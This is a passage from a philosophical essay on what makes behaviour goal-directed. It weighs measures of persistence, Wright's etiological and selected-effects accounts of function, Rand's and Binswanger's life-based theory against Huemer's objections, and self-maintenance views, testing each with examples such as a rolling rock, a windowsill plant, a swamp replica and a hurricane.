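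In the other experiment, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. He did this forty times, starting from the centre each time. On average he began to feel the heat about four squares, or ten centimetres, away. Between three and four squares from the source, 85 of his 120 moves (71 per cent) brought him closer, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance, so his persistence there was 0.48. His plasticity was only 0.176, partly because he wandered a good deal before he felt anything. The method also lowered the score. Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line, but the finger could move only along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would score below 1 when the source lay diagonally from the centre.

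The bacteria had low persistence and fairly high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea warn against using these results to compare the two species, because the tasks were so different. They conclude that being goal-directed comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The measurements fit that conclusion, but they come from only two set-ups, and the human data come from one person's finger.

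The same formulas give awkward results for the rock. If the valley floor is its goal and the slope is even, every move brings it closer. With R at one half, its persistence is 1, over twenty times the bacterium's. Its plasticity is also 1, because it rolls straight down. The ball in the bowl has a persistence near 0, because it keeps swinging past the bottom and spends about as much time moving away as moving closer. In a bowl filled with honey, the ball would creep directly to the bottom, and its persistence would be 1.

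Lee and McShea say that their measures cannot show whether a system is goal-directed and are meant for systems that people already agree about. Their formula does let an observer correct for influences unrelated to the goal. The observer could therefore include the slope in R, and the rock would lose its perfect score. But the observer must already have decided that the slope isn't guiding the rock to a goal.

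### Mistakes, success and giving up

Measures of this kind record what a system does, and two proposals from 2025 add that it can do the wrong thing. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) hold in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed action can be correct or mistaken. To be correct, it has to start when the organism needs it, stop at the right time and be about the right size.

Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. An injury to a blood vessel exposes collagen, a large protein in the vessel's wall. Blood cells called platelets react to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids on the collagen, not to the injury itself. They call this sequence a marker, meaning something that reliably accompanies what an organism has to deal with. Feeding works similarly. An animal that ate until its tissues had enough nutrients would eat for hours too long, so a stretched stomach, among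 other signals, ends the meal.

Powers's test tends to identify a marker rather than what it is a marker for. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day and so keep the light around them fairly constant. An experimenter with a lamp can show that the plankton respond to light, but the movement probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators. Similarly, an experimenter who offered platelets the right amino acids with no wound present would see them clot, and might conclude that clotting has nothing to do with wounds.

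Hill and colleagues say that such a clot is a mistake. In real arteries, a fatty deposit sometimes exposes the same sequence, and the resulting clot blocks the vessel. They give the same answer to an objection that the philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. When an immune system attacks the body's own cells, it uses all its usual machinery, so Nagel seems forced to say that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the system's goal is still to destroy infections, but it has misidentified its target.

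This seems right about the immune system, but it depends on knowing the goal beforehand. Hill and colleagues start by assuming that organisms have survival goals, such as getting food and avoiding predators, and say they know of no argument against this assumption. Huemer would object, because he denies that an unconscious organism aims at anything.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), also start from the possibility of error. Scientists often describe a goal as an attractor, a state that a system moves toward from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Barandiaran and Rama argue that if a goal were only that, the main goal of every living thing would be to die, and no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal.

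Barandiaran and Rama therefore look at the whole course of an action. The action has to start because of the goal. A man who finds a fifty-euro note on the pavement wasn't walking in order to find it, though he does bend down in order to pick it up. While the action continues, the agent must be able to make up for small disturbances and change its method when something blocks the way. An agent that succeeds then stops and turns to something else, and one that fails adjusts the attempt, tries another method or gives up. A malfunctioning washing machine that runs the same programme over and over does none of these things, which they call blind repetition.

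They apply this to a well-known error in infants. An adult hides a toy in one place several times, and a baby of eight to twelve months finds it there each time. When the adult then hides it somewhere else as the baby watches, and a few seconds pass, the baby reaches for the old place. On the attractor view, the baby's reaching is simply directed at the old place, whereas they hold that the baby wants the toy and has made a mistake.

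The requirements about endings separate the ball from the thirsty woman, because the bottom of the bowl attracts the ball just as strongly after it arrives, while the woman stops looking for water once she drinks. The requirements help much less with the plant. Barandiaran and Rama wrote them for the behaviour of creatures with nervous systems, and connect them to a further theory about how such creatures maintain themselves. A plant that bends toward a window can compensate when someone turns its pot, but it is hard to say what would count as the plant trying another method or giving up.

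## Whether the behaviour occurs because of its result

A plant on a windowsill may have no second method to try, but one can still ask why it bends. The natural answer is that bending gets plants more light. Nobody would answer that it gives them longer shadows. The American philosopher Larry Wright built an account of goals on this contrast. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976) he holds that a system does B for the sake of G when, and only when, two things are true:

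1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Wright's first clause adds little to the result reading, but the "because" clause is new. It concerns why a system behaves as it does, whereas persistence and plasticity concern what the system would do if something interfered with it.

The rolling rock meets the first clause, since rolling downhill tends to give a rock kinetic energy. But it rolls because it is round and heavy and the ground slopes, not because it will gain energy. A rock that slides through deep mud at a constant speed gains no further kinetic energy, but it still keeps moving downhill.

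The clause also excludes the ball in the bowl, which troubled Nagel so much. The slope at each point makes the ball move as it does there. The bottom of the bowl explains where the ball ends up, since an observer who knows the bowl's shape can predict this without knowing where the ball started. An end state can therefore explain where a process finishes without being the reason the process occurs. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this kind of explanation an equilibrium explanation, and Nahas (2025) discusses it in *Organisms as Agents*. Sober's example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. When one sex is scarce, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, so the ratio drifts back toward one to one. Nobody infers that the population is aiming at equal numbers.

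### Past results and present behaviour

Wright's second clause doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one, because "it tends to bring about G" can be a fact about the past. The clause can seem to require this because the plant bends before it catches the light.

Suppose that one plant in a hundred bends toward light, that offspring inherit the habit, and that the extra light allows a bending plant to leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 that a straight plant leaves. The ratio of bending plants to straight ones starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, so after *n* generations it is

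ratio = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

After a hundred generations the factor 1.1ⁿ is about 13,800. Bending plants outnumber straight ones by about 139 to 1 and make up more than 99 per cent of the population. The figures are invented, but they show that each gain in light came before the plants whose existence it helps to explain. The plant on the sill bends because it inherited a mechanism that spread because it brought light to its ancestors, and this would still be true if someone closed the curtains for good tomorrow.

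In *Function and Teleology*, Garson describes the general pattern as a cycle. A thing produces an effect, and by doing so it either lasts longer or gives rise to more things of its kind, which then produce the effect too.

When someone fetches a glass of water, the earlier event is in her mind. As Garson explains such cases, her idea of the result, together with her other beliefs and desires, causes her to act, and she has the idea before she has the water. This avoids backward causation, but it fits Wright's wording less well. She goes to the kitchen because she *believes* that going there will get her water, and she would go even if the tap were dry. *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (online 2022) denies for this sort of reason that intentional action has the structure Wright describes. It also argues that Wright cannot account for some behaviour directed at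 impossible goals. The alchemist of the last section seems to be an example, because nothing he does tends to produce the philosopher's stone, so even Wright's first clause fails.

Wright also defined the function of a part, meaning what the part is there to do. The function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Nahas quotes Wright's example of rifles, which have safety catches because the catches prevent accidental discharge. The rifle's designers included the catch for that effect. Likewise, a manufacturer put the metal strip in the thermostat because it controls the heater.

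The usual test for a definition of function comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who pointed out in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959) that a beating heart both circulates the blood and makes the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope. Both are regular results of the beating, but only circulation is its function. On Wright's definition, this is because circulation explains why animals have hearts and the sounds don't. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left descendants, and silent hearts would have served them equally well.

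The definition also allows for failure. A heart with a torn valve still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on why there are hearts, not on how well this one works. The same idea helps explain what Scheffler's cat is doing at the empty mousehole. Cats crouch at holes because doing so has often enough brought them or their ancestors mice. It has not brought them cream, so the cat is waiting for a mouse rather than for cream, even though the hole is empty.

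Nahas finds a second account of goals in Wright, on which a goal explains behaviour in its own right and no causal description is equivalent to that explanation. Wright thought that we can often simply see the goal, as when a rabbit flees or a squirrel builds a nest. That may be true of rabbits, but it doesn't help with the plant, because Rand and Huemer look at the same plant and disagree. On the causal reading, they both at least have something to investigate.

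### A rock that rolls because it rolled

Huemer's rock fails the "because" clause so easily that it hardly tests it. A harder case, which is neither Huemer's nor Wright's, needs a second slope. Let the 100-kilogram rock start 20 metres above a dip, and let a ridge on the other side rise 8 metres from the bottom of the dip. Ignoring friction losses, the rock reaches the dip with 19,620 joules of kinetic energy. Climbing the ridge takes

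100 × 9.81 × 8 = 7,848 joules

so the rock crosses the top with 11,772 joules left and rolls down the far side. Had it started only 5 metres up, it would have reached the dip with 4,905 joules, stopped partway up the ridge and rolled back.

The rock is rolling down the far side partly because its earlier rolling gave it kinetic energy. Rolling downhill tends to produce kinetic energy, and here the rolling seems to occur because it has that tendency. If that is all Wright's clauses require, the rock is rolling for the sake of kinetic energy.

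In the published counterexamples, a result helps keep a thing in existence or in place but is not what the thing is for. Bedau describes a stick that floats down a stream and lodges against a rock. The stick creates a backwash that holds it there, which keeps the backwash going. Christopher Boorse, criticizing Wright in *Wright on functions* (1976), imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine gas. Before he can mend it, the escaping gas knocks him out. The break is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its purpose. Garson adds a case that undermines Hempel's example. If a doctor hears something wrong in a patient's heart sounds and saves her life, then her heart is still there partly because of the sounds it makes.

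A defender of Wright could reply that these cases satisfy the clause only if "because" is read loosely. In each case, something else could have supplied the same result without changing what happened next. If someone had catapulted the rock into the dip with 19,620 joules, it would still have crossed the ridge. A pump could have pressed the stick against the rock, and the scientist could have been overcome by fumes from another pipe. The rock crosses because it has the energy, and it makes no difference that rolling generally produces energy. By contrast, if every plant had received full light whichever way it grew, bending plants would have left no more offspring than straight ones and would still be one in a hundred. Bending spread because it brought plants light that they would otherwise have missed.

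I would not rest Wright's case on this alone, because the rock did get its energy from rolling. People ordinarily call something a cause even when another cause would have produced the same effect without it. The stricter reading adds to what Wright wrote, so it needs to be stated separately.

### Selection among alternatives

The plants differ from the rock in that some bent and others did not, and the ones that bent did better. Philosophers of biology have mostly repaired Wright's account by requiring a history of this kind. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation on functional explanation in biology and anthropology, says that an item can meet Wright's "because" condition if it is selected from a variety of options for having the result in question. The repaired accounts are called selected-effects accounts because they identify a trait's function with the effect for which selection favoured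 it.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a proper function of an organ or an instinctive behaviour as, roughly, something its ancestors did that helped them proliferate. Karen Neander similarly defines a part's function as whatever earlier parts of that type did to help the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, so that natural selection favoured the genes behind it. In a standard formula given by Buller, there must have been selection for the trait "over alternative items" because of the effect. He also argues that the literature contains two theories under one name, the weaker of which requires only that the effect helped ancestors to pass the trait on, whether or not rival variants were present. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, considers much of the work since Wright's 1973 article on functions to be refining Wright's original idea.

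The requirement rules out the awkward cases. The break in the hose left no descendants and never competed with other breaks. The stick is a single object with no lineage. The patient's heart sounds saved her, but hearts did not spread because doctors could hear them. The rock on the far side of the ridge inherited nothing from rocks that rolled before it. A selected effect also doesn't have to be common, which solves the angler's problem of frequent failure. Very few sperm reach an egg, but reaching one is still what sperm are for, because all later sperm descend from the few that succeeded.

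This account only partly supports Rand. It makes the light, and not the shadow, a goal of the plant on the windowsill without appealing to a mind, so Huemer's choice between natural ends and bare results is incomplete. But selection favours whatever gets genes into the next generation, and an organism's survival matters only so far as it helps with that. Nahas mentions salmon, which swim upriver to spawn and die of the effort. The sting that kills Huemer's bee evolved because it protects a colony of relatives. If history determines the goal, then life isn't the single goal of every living thing, and the gene copies that Huemer offered as an absurd alternative look like the better candidate. Binswanger tries to avoid this conclusion by also requiring that the result benefit the organism.

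A milder form of the problem of too many goals also returns. Bending brought light, which led to sugar, then growth, then seeds. Each of these results helps to explain why plants bend, so each could be the goal. The shadow is excluded because it isn't part of this causal chain, but the account gives no way to choose among the results that are.

It is less clear why reproduction should matter so much. Many people think that learning and brain development also give things functions, though neither involves reproduction. In a newborn animal, for example, several nerve endings connect to the same muscle fibre and compete until only one is left. Garson has since proposed a wider version of the selected-effects account that includes such cases. On this version, a trait can have a function because things with the trait lasted longer than things without it, even if neither kind made copies.

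This may let rocks qualify after all. On a beach with hard and soft rocks, the waves wear away the soft ones first, and after enough time most of the rocks left are hard. Hardness is common on this beach because it resists wear. Unlike the ridge case, this one involves a comparison. If a sea wall had sheltered all the rocks, the hard ones would not have become a larger share. Garson denies that resisting the waves is the function of a rock's hardness, because he thinks functions belong only to members of a population, meaning things whose chances of lasting depend on one another. When one nerve ending wins a muscle fibre, another loses it, but a hard rock's survival does not affect that of a soft rock ten metres away.

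The reply works for rocks that lie apart. On a beach, though, surf throws stones against each other and the hard ones grind down the soft ones, so their chances of lasting partly depend on one another. Garson could require a closer kind of competition, but the more he has to specify it, the more he seems to be choosing the condition to get the right answer about rocks.

Going back to reproduction wouldn't quite settle the question either. Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, considers clay crystals, which can grow, break up and seed new crystals that repeat their flaws. A flaw that made crystals spread faster would become more common through something very like natural selection, but few people would say that the crystals had the flaw in order to spread. Anyone who accepts the selected-effects account must either accept that some clay could, at least in principle,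 have purposes or add a further condition. Outside biology, the political theorist Jon Elster has asked whether social institutions have any such history of selection.

### First generations and second uses

Accounts that define function by evolutionary history have trouble with new traits. Suppose the first plant to bend toward light did so because of a chance mutation. None of its ancestors bent, so on the selected-effects account its bending had no function, even though it caught the light exactly as its descendants would. Bigelow and Pargetter object that such theories rule out explaining a trait's evolution by the function it served, because the trait acquires a function only after that evolution has happened.

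The complaint seems right about the word "function" but less damaging to the explanation. A biologist can still say that bending spread because it brought in light, though she can't call the light a function in the first generation. This leaves an odd boundary, since nobody could say whether the light would count as a function by the second generation, or by the tenth.

Tugby, in *Teleology*, collects further cases in which a trait's present use differs from its original one. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and digging seems to be a function of the flippers now, whatever they evolved for. One conjecture is that birds' enlarged feathers first helped them catch insects, and another is that bones first stored minerals such as phosphate. Traits can also outlast their original use, as with the whale's pelvis and the eyes of some fish that live in darkness. If past selection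 were enough to give a trait a function, those eyes would still have the function of seeing.

One remedy is to count only recent selection. Turtles whose flippers dug badly have presumably left fewer young for a very long time, so digging still qualifies as a function, and the cave fish's eyes lose their function once selection stops maintaining them. This covers most of the examples, but not a use too new to have been selected for. Tugby follows Garson in thinking that biologists use the word "function" to ask two different questions. One is why a part is there, which only its history can answer. The other is what the part contributes to the working of the whole, which a physiologist can answer without knowing anything about ancestors. William Harvey, for example, worked out the circulation of the blood more than two hundred years before Darwin published his theory of evolution.

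### The accidental duplicate

The most extreme new thing is an organism with no history. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical replica of him. Suppose the lightning produces a replica of the thirsty woman instead. The replica's heart beats, her kidneys regulate the water in her blood, and she gets up and walks to the kitchen. But she inherited none of this from ancestors, so on the selected-effects account her heart has no function, and if it stops it hasn't malfunctioned. On the same account, a replica of the windowsill plant would bend toward the window, but the light wouldn't be its goal.

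Millikan accepts consequences of this sort. Her definition, she writes, "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions." A comparison with banknotes makes this position seem less strange. A perfect copy of a banknote is not a banknote if it came from the wrong press, even though no examination of the paper would reveal the difference. But the comparison is limited, because people care where money was printed only by agreement, whereas a cardiologist examining the replica would look for the same faults as in the original and offer the same treatment.

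After ten minutes, the replica's heart meets the "because" clause in Wright's original wording. It is there because it has been pumping, since otherwise the woman would have died and the heart would have begun to decay. It meets the clause by lasting, not by leaving descendants, which was the other half of Garson's cycle. But the stick meets the clause in the same way. Requiring selection would exclude the stick, but it would also exclude the replica. Anyone who lets in the replica because her heart keeps itself going needs another reason to exclude the stick.

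Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, prefers to leave evolutionary history out of the definition of teleology because he thinks including it makes the definition too narrow. He develops Wright's idea in terms of higher-order causation, in which the fact that one thing causes another is itself a cause of something. This is close to the stricter reading of "because", which the rock failed because its crossing depended on its energy and not on any general connection between rolling and energy. Koons's account may not help with the replica, though, because when she first stands up, no connection between walking to kitchens and getting water has yet affected her, even though her brain is arranged as if it had.

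### What the trait is for and what the animal is after

Even with a normal history, the function of a trait can differ from what its owner is trying to do. Okasha distinguishes two debates that use the phrase "goal-directed". One is about the apparent purposiveness of living processes in general. The other, among researchers who study animal cognition, is about whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. A selected-effects account applies mainly to the first. On such an account, animals get thirsty because thirst kept their ancestors supplied with water. But the woman may want the water to swallow a pill, or to win a bet about how fast she can drink it. People also smoke and whistle, to use Nahas's examples, and it would be hard to find the goal of either in anything that helped their ancestors.

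An individual's own past can fill some of the gap. A cat that scratches at the bedroom door at six every morning may do so because scratching has brought breakfast before. None of its ancestors is likely to have got breakfast this way. The cat tried several things and kept the one that worked, which is at least a comparison among alternatives. If the owner began to serve breakfast at six whether or not the cat scratched, the scratching would probably fade, whereas the rock would still cross the ridge if it were given its energy free.

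But some goals have no past success of either kind behind them. Suppose the thirsty woman is staying in an unfamiliar house where the water is off, and she climbs onto the roof to drink from a rain barrel. Neither she nor anyone in her family has ever climbed a roof for water, so no past success explains the climb. If the barrel is empty, there will be no success to explain a later climb either. She climbs because she wants to drink and thinks there is water up there.

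## Needs, benefit and self-maintenance

The woman on the roof has never drunk from a rain barrel before, but she would die within days if she found nothing to drink. Her climb also leaves footprints on the tiles, which make no difference to her. Perhaps, then, a goal is a result that benefits the system. Rand's defenders built their theory of goals on this idea, and some philosophers of biology with no interest in her ethics hold a similar view. The idea also seems to explain why the rock has no goal, since it is hard to see how moving faster could be good for a rock.

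### Existence that depends on action

Rand's ethics starts from the claim that only living things must act to stay in existence. Binswanger calls this "conditionality" in *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* (1990). He writes that survival is an achievement that an organism must "continuously" win and re-win. An organism therefore has needs, which are conditions it must satisfy by its own action to go on existing. Unlike a rock, which can last a thousand years without doing anything, a fern soon dies if it stops taking in water.

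Huemer tries five readings of Rand's claim that life exists conditionally and inanimate matter does not, and he finds that none separates the two. He points out that inanimate things can be destroyed, as when a house burns down. Their matter can't be destroyed, but neither can the matter in a fern. If conditional existence required free will, ferns would lack it as well as rocks. An inanimate thing's behaviour can also affect how long it lasts, because a computer that keeps malfunctioning may provoke its owner into destroying it.

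That leaves the possibility that only living things have to do something positive to continue existing. Huemer's counterexample is a storm cloud, which can prolong its existence by absorbing more water vapour and eventually dissipates if it stops. He admits that absorbing vapour isn't much of an activity, but says the same is true of much of what plants, sponges and mussels do. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that the cloud's continued existence is good for the cloud.

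The storm cloud is a better objection than the rock, because a rock has no use for its kinetic energy, whereas vapour keeps a cloud in existence much as food keeps an amoeba alive. Binswanger writes only that inanimate objects can "ordinarily" last in complete passivity, and he leaves the apparent exceptions to later chapters. The length of time a thing can last without acting does not distinguish living things from inanimate ones either, since some dry seeds stay dormant for decades before they sprout, and many clouds last less than an hour.

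### Energy from inside

Rand also described an organism's functions as actions "generated by the organism itself," a phrase Huemer could make nothing of. Members of an online forum on Objectivism, who discussed Binswanger's book chapter by chapter, tried to say what it means. According to Ray (1994), in *Self-Generation*, Binswanger counts a process as self-generated if it meets these conditions:

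- The immediate energy for it comes from a source inside the body and integral to it.
- The body as a whole can use that energy in several different ways.
- A mechanism in the body controls which way it uses the energy.

A compressed spring releases energy of its own, but it lacks the mechanism needed for self-generated action. A leaf tumbling in the wind gets its energy from the wind, so a stronger gust moves it more. In a self-generated action, the energy released need not match the energy of its trigger. Ray also describes someone diving from a cliff into a lake. The leap is self-generated, but the fall is not, even though the diver wants to fall. After the leap, gravity would bring anyone down, whatever they wanted.

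The rock meets one of these requirements, since a small trigger can release a large amount of energy, as when a faint rustle sends a deer running. If a push of one joule tips the 100-kilogram rock over the edge of the 20-metre hill, the rock reaches the foot with 19,620 joules of kinetic energy. But it fails the other requirements. Its potential energy depends on its distance from the centre of the Earth, so strictly the energy belongs to the rock and the Earth together. No part of the rock can use that energy for anything except going down.

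This makes "self-generated" clear enough to exclude the rock, but it also covers some machines. A battery-powered robot carries its own energy, and its program determines whether that energy goes to the wheels or to an arm. Ray is also dissatisfied with her attempt to distinguish a cell's respiration from the chemical reactions that make it up. She wonders whether Binswanger would accept that some inanimate processes are self-generated to a degree.

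### Robots with nothing to lose

Rand's example of a thing without values is an immortal robot that nothing can damage or change. Huemer complains that she leaves out everything important about it. If the robot isn't conscious, he agrees that it has no values, but this suggests that values depend on consciousness and not on life. If it is conscious but has no desires, feelings or moral beliefs, he again agrees, but then values seem to depend on having some of these. He then imagines an immortal robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and believes that socialism is a great evil. It is hard to believe that this robot values nothing. Rand could reply that an immortal thing couldn't have such feelings, but she would need an argument for that.

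In his letter to Nozick on Check Your Premises, Binswanger imagines the robot gathering stones into piles and leaving footprints as it walks. Neither result affects the robot's survival. So, if we set aside what its designers wanted, Binswanger sees no reason to call the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. He thinks a thing can act toward a goal only if it has something at stake in the outcome, and that what is ultimately at stake is its life. In Hempel's example of the heart, he says circulation is the heart's goal and sound is not, partly because only circulation benefits the animal's life.

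Binswanger claims that without reference to life there is "no means" of telling a goal from an effect. That seems too strong. He doesn't mention what the robot does if someone scatters its stones. If it piles them up again but never replaces footprints washed away by rain, an observer who uses Powers's test has a reason to treat the piles differently from the footprints. The robot therefore doesn't prove that goals require benefit. Binswanger could reply that a ball also returns to the bottom of its bowl, and nobody takes this to be the ball's goal. That example shows why someone might want to add benefit to persistence.

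Nozick asked why the robot couldn't read Rand's philosophical novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and act on its values. Binswanger's first answer is that one of those arguments would convince the robot that it can't have values. His more serious answer is that the robot's movements still wouldn't be directed at anything, because their outcome makes no difference to the robot. But here Binswanger assumes that a thing needs a stake in its own survival to have values, which is the claim Nozick was questioning.

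A post on Check Your Premises that introduces the letter quotes the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of a related objection. Nozick charged Rand with begging the question by assuming that nothing can harm a non-living thing. The encyclopedia notes that real robots can suffer damage through their own failure to work well. A robot with a flat battery has arguably only stopped, since someone can recharge it a year later, whereas nobody can revive a starved dog. But an engineer could remove this difference by building a robot whose circuits melt unless it keeps its own cooling pump running. Its existence would then depend on its activity. Anyone who says that conditional existence creates a stake would have to say that this robot has one.

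### Running the rock through Binswanger's formula

A beneficial result is not necessarily a goal. A rock that rolls into a stream may dam it, flood a meadow and save the reeds there from drought, but it does not roll for the reeds' sake. For a result to be a goal, its benefit must be connected to the reason the behaviour occurs.

Binswanger's book gives a causal explanation of behaviour that consciousness doesn't guide. According to Enright's *Goal-Causation* (1995), Binswanger looks for the immediate causes of such behaviour in a fuel, a mechanism that directs the use of the fuel, and a stimulus that triggers it. When a plant bends toward a window, the fuel is sugar, the mechanism is whatever makes the stem grow unevenly, and the stimulus is light from one side. Binswanger holds, in the formula Enright quotes, that the fuel and mechanism themselves result from the "survival benefit that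 past instances of the goal have provided." The plant can bend toward light now because earlier light kept it or its ancestors alive.

Thomas (1995), in *Goal-Causation and Natural Selection*, reports that Binswanger draws goal-directed action as a spiral. An action achieves its goal, which helps the organism survive and so act again. For example, the heart pumps blood, which brings oxygen to the heart muscle and allows it to contract again.

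The formula combines Wright's demand that the behaviour occur because of its result with a demand that the result do some good. The rock fails nearly every part of it:

- **Self-generated action.** The rock's energy comes from its position on the hill, and the rock can't direct it to any other use.
- **A mechanism that responds to a stimulus.** A push may start the rock moving, but nothing in the rock determines which pushes count as a signal to roll.
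- **A mechanism, and a fuel, that exist because of past benefit.** Frost may have split the rock from a cliff, and an earthquake may have raised the hill. Neither event happened because rolling had ever helped a rock.
- **A result that aids survival.** A rock moving at 16.7 metres per second is more likely to crack than one lying still.

We can imagine a rock that does better on the points about history and survival. Suppose storms throw stones of all shapes onto a bank above a beach. The round ones roll down the landward side, out of reach of the waves, while the flat ones stay on top and wear away. After a few centuries most of the surviving stones are round, and they survived because they rolled. If someone carries one back to the top and it rolls down again, it is doing what preserved it before. But its energy still comes from its position and no mechanism directs it, so the formula excludes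 it only by requiring self-generated action. Binswanger therefore needs that requirement, which Huemer dismissed as unintelligible.

The formula also implies, though less firmly, that keeping a room warm isn't a thermostat's own goal. A thermostat with a battery has a fuel, a mechanism and a trigger, and it exists because earlier thermostats kept rooms warm, but the warmth benefited the people in the rooms rather than the thermostats. Huemer could object that keeping a room warm does help a thermostat to last, because people throw out thermostats that don't work, as they do with computers.

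Enright was a sympathetic reader, but she found the formula unconvincing because it depends only on the past. Some organism must have been the first to act in a given way, and under this formula its action had no goal. The selected-effects account has the same difficulty with new traits. Enright argues that animals explore and try things out before they know what will follow, and that a plant grows in one direction after another until it gets around a rock and reaches the sun. She thinks the goal of such action is always to satisfy the organism's present needs, so it doesn't require any earlier success. She is less persuasive when she adds that organs such as the eye are too unlikely to have arisen through a long series of chance mutations. Biologists explain the eye by selection as well as chance, and selection preserves each small improvement while the next one arises.

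Her other complaint is that words like "directive" and "organization" already imply a goal, so Binswanger assumes what he is trying to explain. He can probably answer this. The metal strip in a thermostat directs current to the heater, and an engineer can describe how it does this without mentioning its purpose.

### Survival or reproduction

It is less clear whose survival has to benefit. According to Thomas, Binswanger recognises two ways past success can lead to present action. In "ontogenetic selection," an organism's own earlier actions kept it alive to repeat them, as with the heartbeat. In "genetic selection," an action helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce. Binswanger counts this too as a contribution to the present organism's survival, since without it the organism wouldn't exist. He is trying to keep the individual's life as the goal of everything an organism does, as Rand's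 ethics requires.

Thomas thinks this works surprisingly well, but ageing troubles him. In most species the body repairs itself less well after the age of reproduction, and he supposes this happens so that the old don't compete with the young. If so, selection has favoured a process that harms the individual and benefits the next generation. Most biologists, however, doubt that ageing exists for the sake of anything. The usual explanation is that selection does little to preserve good repair at ages few wild animals reach. Ageing would then be a mere result, and Binswanger wouldn't have to find a benefit in it.

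The bee that dies when it stings is a harder case. A defender of Binswanger could argue that the bee's genes determine what it does, so it can only behave as its earlier relatives did. If those bees hadn't stung intruders, the hive would probably have perished and this bee would never have hatched. On this view, being the kind of bee that stings gave it the only life it could have had, and people who object that it would live longer if it flew away are comparing its behaviour with something it can't do.

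This shows that the bee owes its existence to earlier stings, but not that its own sting helps it survive. Suppose a man exists only because his grandfather rescued his grandmother from a shipwreck. Even if he has inherited his grandfather's courage and can't help going to the rescue when a ship sinks, he doesn't prolong his life by drowning in the attempt. The defender could also say that, outside human life, acting for one's survival and acting for one's genes are the same thing. But then nothing in biology favours Rand's description over Huemer's, and her argument for egoism requires the goal to be the individual's own life.

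### Bedau on what the ball lacks

Bedau's view does not depend on that dispute. He arrived at the idea of benefit by considering the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when displaced, but he thinks this return is not a goal because nothing benefits from it.

Bedau tests this by adding a benefit without changing the physics. He first imagines an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The animal keeps its balance by keeping the object at the bottom, so the object's movement contributes to a goal. He then imagines people who place an ordinary marble and bowl on surfaces to find out how steady the surfaces are. Here the marble's behaviour serves the people's goal. Bedau argues that the benefit makes the difference, and not the larger and more complicated system, because a solar system full of moons and comets may contain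 a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

But Huemer's cloud shows that Bedau needs to say what counts as a benefit. Bedau holds, roughly, that a result is good for something only if the thing has interests of its own, the result promotes those interests or forms part of them, and the benefit doesn't depend on what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant in this sense, though the plant has no feelings about it. He contrasts the plant with the vortex that forms when a bath drains. Water must keep flowing in for the vortex to last, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

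Most people would agree with Bedau about the vortex and say the same about the cloud. But he concedes that explaining why plants have interests and sticks and stones do not would take a theory of value, which he doesn't offer. Someone who doubts that plants have interests, as Huemer might, would find no reason here to change their mind.

### A cell, a candle flame and a hurricane

Organisational accounts are attempts to explain what a plant has that a vortex lacks. The philosophers Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno helped to develop them, and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the approach as a way to base talk of ends and functions on benefit to the organism. The central idea is self-maintenance, in which a system's activity helps maintain the conditions for its own existence. In the simplest version, a part's function is whatever it contributes to this activity, provided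 that the activity in turn keeps the part in existence.

In a living cell, enzymes break down nutrients and use the energy to build more enzymes and new material for the cell's outer membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes together. If it bursts, they drift apart and stop working, and without new material the membrane decays. So the membrane has the function of holding the enzymes together, because doing this helps keep the membrane itself in repair.

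The philosopher Hans Jonas had drawn a similar contrast between organisms and stones in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Hverven and Netland (2021) explain in *Projection or encounter* that he thought a stone remains the same stone because it is made of the same matter. An organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings and remains the same organism because its form continues. It has to act to maintain that form. The rock on the hill was a rock before it rolled and will still be one when it stops, and gaining speed does nothing to keep it in existence.

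These accounts base functions on what a system is doing now, so they handle some cases that are difficult for Wright's account. They imply that the swamp replica's heart has a function from its first minutes, because it keeps alive the body that keeps it alive. They also imply that the stick in the stream has no function, because its backwash neither produces nor repairs it. If the backwash stopped, the stick would float away intact.

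A candle flame is harder to exclude. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the heat turns the liquid into vapour, which burns and produces more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. Wax and air continually pass through the flame while its shape stays much the same, as nutrients pass through a cell. If self-maintenance were enough for having goals, the flame would have the goal of drawing up wax, but not of lighting the room, because the light does nothing to keep it burning.

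A hurricane maintains itself on a larger scale. Water evaporates from a warm sea, and the moist air rises. As the vapour condenses, it releases heat, which makes the air rise faster and lowers the pressure beneath it. Winds blow in toward the centre, picking up more moisture. The storm weakens over land because it loses this supply. Huemer used a small cloud as an objection to Rand, but a hurricane is an even closer parallel to a living thing because its own winds gather the moisture it needs.

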